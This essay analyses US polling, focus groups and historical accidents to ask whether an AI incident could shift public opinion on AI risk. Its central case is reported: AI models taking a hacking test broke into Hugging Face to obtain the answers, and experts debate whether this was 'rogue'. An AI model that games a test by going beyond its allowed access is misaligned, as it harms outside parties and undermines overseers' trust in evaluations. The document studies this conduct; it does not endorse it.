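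In September, Quinnipiac's respondents were also more concerned about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous AI agents (33%). The poll came two months after an incident in which AI models had acted on their own, and just after weeks of warnings about more such incidents.

Other September polls have the same timing problem. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes an Economist/YouGov poll of September 18 to 21. Concern may have been rising quickly, but by then people had heard about both the incident and the calls for a slowdown. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news of AI companies' September calls for slower development and more oversight.

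None of these polls separates the effect of the Hugging Face incident from that of the September warnings. If the break-in helped persuade company leaders to issue those warnings, some of the public's reaction to the warnings was an indirect effect of the incident, and treating them only as a separate cause would understate the incident's effect.

### A survey under way when the news broke

The Rutgers survey offers the best chance of measuring the direct effect of OpenAI's disclosure. Its 5,154 adult respondents answered between July 5 and August 1, some before the disclosure and others after it. Both groups saw the same questions within the same four weeks, well before the September warnings. If the groups were equal in size, a change of about three points in the share who were worried would be distinguishable from chance.

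However, Rutgers reported one figure for the whole period, with half of Americans worried about AI. It also found that the share angry about AI had risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30%, but that comparison covers more than a year and a half of other news.

Researchers who split the sample by date would need to weight each group separately. Rutgers used an opt-in online sample with quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region, and as quotas fill up, the people who answer late can differ from those who answer early. Some of those questioned after July 21 would not have heard about the break-in, so the comparison would understate its effect on those who had. Because the survey ended 11 days after the disclosure, it could capture only the first reaction.

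## Would a warning shot change public opinion?

The argument that a warning shot would produce lasting public pressure has four premises: people would hear about the incident, they would see it as evidence of danger, the reaction would cross party lines, and it would last long enough for politicians to respond. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise had a 75% chance of holding if the earlier ones did. All four would then hold only about one time in three (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32), so people who find every premise plausible can easily be too confident in the conclusion. An incident could still matter if one premise failed, for example if only one party's voters reacted.

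### Hearing about it

The Hugging Face incident made national news. Two days after the disclosure, ABC News ran an Associated Press story, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), with "warning shot" in its headline. In August, CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026) quoted the company's chief executive calling the episode "very weird and unprecedented".

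Many people seem to have missed the incident anyway. Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women on July 28 and 29 and August 13 and 20. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), most participants had not heard of the incident before their session. A few focus groups can't provide a national percentage, but they show that heavy coverage doesn't guarantee wide awareness. Early in 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that nearly eight in ten Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, but that evidently doesn't mean they follow particular incidents.

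Low awareness would also help explain why national polls showed so little change. If three in ten adults had heard of the break-in and one in ten of those became worried because of it, the share of all adults who were worried would rise by only three points, which an ordinary poll could easily miss. The flat polls are therefore weak evidence about how people would react to an incident that everyone knew about.

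A worse incident, such as an attack that shut hospitals or emptied bank accounts, would reach people who never read technology news. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, the intruder reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI was lucky the breach hit another AI company instead of ordinary people.

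### Seeing it as evidence of danger

Engagious used dial tests, in which participants turn a dial to register their reactions as they listen. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because AI company leaders Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the leaders' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. This account had a "sizable persuasive effect". Many participants were horrified, and future risks that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

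Distrust of AI company leaders may be part of the reason. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in these leaders, including 45% who had none. People need less trust in them to believe that something happened than to believe their predictions, although in this case much of the story also came from OpenAI.

The comparison between the two rounds is suggestive, but it is not an experiment. Engagious gave no scores for the size of the effect, and it also changed other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and it acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. Either change could have made the second script more persuasive. The groups were also small and moderated, and Engagious was looking for a message that would build support for safety rules. Participants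 heard about jobs, children and privacy before they heard about the incident, whereas most people would see such a story in a headline, with no one to explain why it mattered.

A better test would randomly assign a large sample to read about the incident, the leaders' warnings or neither, then question everyone again a few weeks later. It should measure policy support separately from worry. In the first round, participants supported all six policies Engagious proposed whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so making them more worried might have added little support.

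The models were taking a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. Experts disagreed about what this meant. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told the Associated Press that it was a warning shot against making models smarter. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, called the break-in cheating and rejected the idea that the system had run amok. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker.

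Soares and Woodward could agree on nearly all the facts. A system that breaks into another company to pass a test can be dangerous without malice, and AI safety researchers have long worried about systems that pursue an assigned goal by unacceptable means. Hobbhahn took a position between the two. He thought "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, but not if it implied that the models had developed malicious goals. He also pointed out that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. This is a good answer to the claim that the system simply followed instructions.

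Others were less alarmed. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* that researchers considered the attack noisy, old-school and stoppable. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the same abilities help defenders. He added that OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, benefits when investors take stories about dangerous models as evidence that the models are powerful.

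People who accept that an incident was serious can still draw different lessons from it. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that within a week of the disclosure, dozens of AI companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia had formed an alliance to build open-source AI tools for cyber defence. Many AI safety advocates drew nearly the opposite lesson, because users can sometimes strip the safeguards from open models. A member of the public could reasonably conclude that nobody should build smarter systems, but could also reasonably conclude that OpenAI was careless or that companies need better defences, neither of which is a demand to stop.

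*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) offers some evidence of how people respond to arguments about the danger. The paper reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, four months before the disclosure. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35. Before and after the event, attendees chose a range for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

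The mean estimate rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match did not change their estimate. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but these figures are the midpoints of two neighbouring answers, 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could jump by 20 points even if only a few people changed their answers.

Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered it. Most Americans' knowledge of it is closer to the first group's, so this mildly supports the idea that an incident could persuade them. However, the participants had chosen to spend an evening hearing about AI and extinction, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. They answered the second survey at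 the event, where some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The study also didn't check whether the change lasted.

### Crossing party lines

In the summer of 2025, Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried about AI. According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. But the Democratic figure had risen from 31% in 2021, while the Republican figure had fallen nine points since 2023. If those trends continued, Democrats would have become the more worried party in 2026 even without an AI incident.

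| Pollster | Dates | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% |
| YouGov | February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
| YouGov (2026) | May 9–11, 2026 | AI is moving too fast | 77% | 68% |
| YouGov (2026) | May 29–June 1, 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
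| YouGov | September 18–21, 2026 | AI risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28, 2026 | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% |

Comparing Pew's near tie with YouGov's 24-point gap over "very serious" risks in September can't measure a change in opinion, because Pew asked about general mood while YouGov asked how serious the risks were. A gap over technology ending humanity had also appeared by early 2026, months before the Hugging Face incident.

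The questions about pace allow a better comparison. In YouGov's two polls before the incident, Democrats were nine and five points more likely than Republicans to think AI was moving too fast. By late September, Ortutay and Sanders reported, the gap in the AP-NORC poll was around 25 points. The change of pollster may explain part of the difference. But if AP-NORC's method simply produced lower figures, both parties should have looked less worried, and only Republicans did. The gap probably widened between spring and autumn, although these polls can't show when or why.

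One possible cause is an elite cue, a statement by a politician, company leader or expert that people use to form their view of an issue. On September 14, President Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over and destroying the world was a "Hoax" (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings*, 2026). He also presented himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). YouGov began its September poll four days after the "Hoax" statement.

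The timing is consistent with Trump's remark influencing Republicans, but they may have been less worried before he made it, and politicians often say what their supporters already think. On YouGov's question about extinction, conservatives were almost exactly as concerned in September 2026 as in 2023. That could be because Trump's remark prevented a rise in concern or because concern would not have risen anyway.

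Republicans were also hearing the opposite message from within their own movement. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter from the conservative campaign group Humans First asking Trump to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. Some Trump allies suspected the group was a front because people from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work, had helped start it.

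Republicans and Democrats have so far agreed more on policy than on how bad the risks are. In early 2026, 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI. In June, the AI Policy Institute described party differences in its own poll as negligible. Even in late September, most people in both parties told AP-NORC that it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control.

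Voters don't yet clearly favor either party on AI. About four in ten Americans trusted neither party on the issue, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side was better equipped to handle it. Supporters of both parties might therefore react similarly to an incident, but politicians could also divide them over it. What politicians say probably matters most when people know little about an event, as most of Engagious's participants did about this one.

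### Lasting long enough to matter

A surge of alarm may not last. In 1972 the political economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which the public suddenly discovers a problem, becomes eager to solve it, realises what a solution would cost and gradually loses interest. But people can keep the opinion they formed about a danger after they stop paying attention to it. Earlier accidents with nuclear power and self-driving cars show both patterns.

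| Accident | Answer | Before | Soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Approve of building more nuclear plants (CBS News/New York Times) | 69% (July 1977) | 46% (April 1979) | 34% (1986, after Chernobyl) |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | Favour more use of nuclear power (Pew) | 47% (October 2010) | 39% (March 2011) | 44% (March 2012) |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | Favour nuclear energy (Gallup) | 57% (early March 2011) | Not asked | 57% (March 2012) |
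| Uber crash, March 2018 | Afraid to ride in a self-driving car (AAA) | 63% (late 2017) | 73% (April 2018) | 71% (January 2019) |

Three Mile Island is the strongest evidence for a lasting reaction. A reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down and released little radiation, but more than 100,000 people left the area. Approval of new plants fell 23 points between July 1977 and April 1979, though some of that fall may have come before the accident. Opposition remained high through the 1980s, but the far worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986 makes it impossible to tell how long the effect of Three Mile Island alone would have lasted.

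The reaction to Fukushima was smaller and shorter. Pew found that support for expanding nuclear power fell by eight points, but more than half of that fall had reversed a year later. Gallup found the same level of support for nuclear energy a year after the accident as it had just before. Support in Gallup's polls then fell to 44% by 2016, well after Fukushima had left the news, and Gallup suggested that cheap petrol had made people less concerned about energy supplies. Ordinary economic changes can evidently move opinion more than a disaster in another country.

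The fatal Uber crash was closer to an AI incident. In March 2018, one of the company's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Fear of riding in such cars rose by ten percentage points in polls by AAA, the American motoring association. Each poll had about 1,000 respondents, so chance would readily explain a change of only about four points. Most of the increase remained nine months later. However, AAA had recorded 78% in early 2017, so the rise reversed much of a recent decline in fear but did not set a new high. Some of the increase may have come from another crash in March 2018, which killed a driver using Tesla's Autopilot.

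The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", which are sudden, rare and harmful events that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. He argued that they matter most when organised groups are ready to use them to press for change, which may be another reason why accidents differ in their effects. The anti-nuclear movement was active before Three Mile Island, and groups such as Humans First could play a similar role after an AI incident.

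These comparisons are an imperfect guide to AI. People can refuse to ride in a self-driving car or oppose a reactor near their home, but many already use AI at work and might not want to give it up. A car crash also shows the harm people fear, whereas a break-in at a software company is alarming mainly because of what more capable systems might do later. Three Mile Island suggests an accident can change opinion without killing anyone, but it still forced nearby families to decide whether to leave their homes.

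Serious nuclear accidents have also been years apart, which gave opinion time to recover. AI incidents may come much more often, and each could involve a more capable system than the last. Repeated incidents might keep the public worried, or people might get used to them. Rethink Priorities suggested that this kind of habituation was already affecting everyday worry about AI in 2025.
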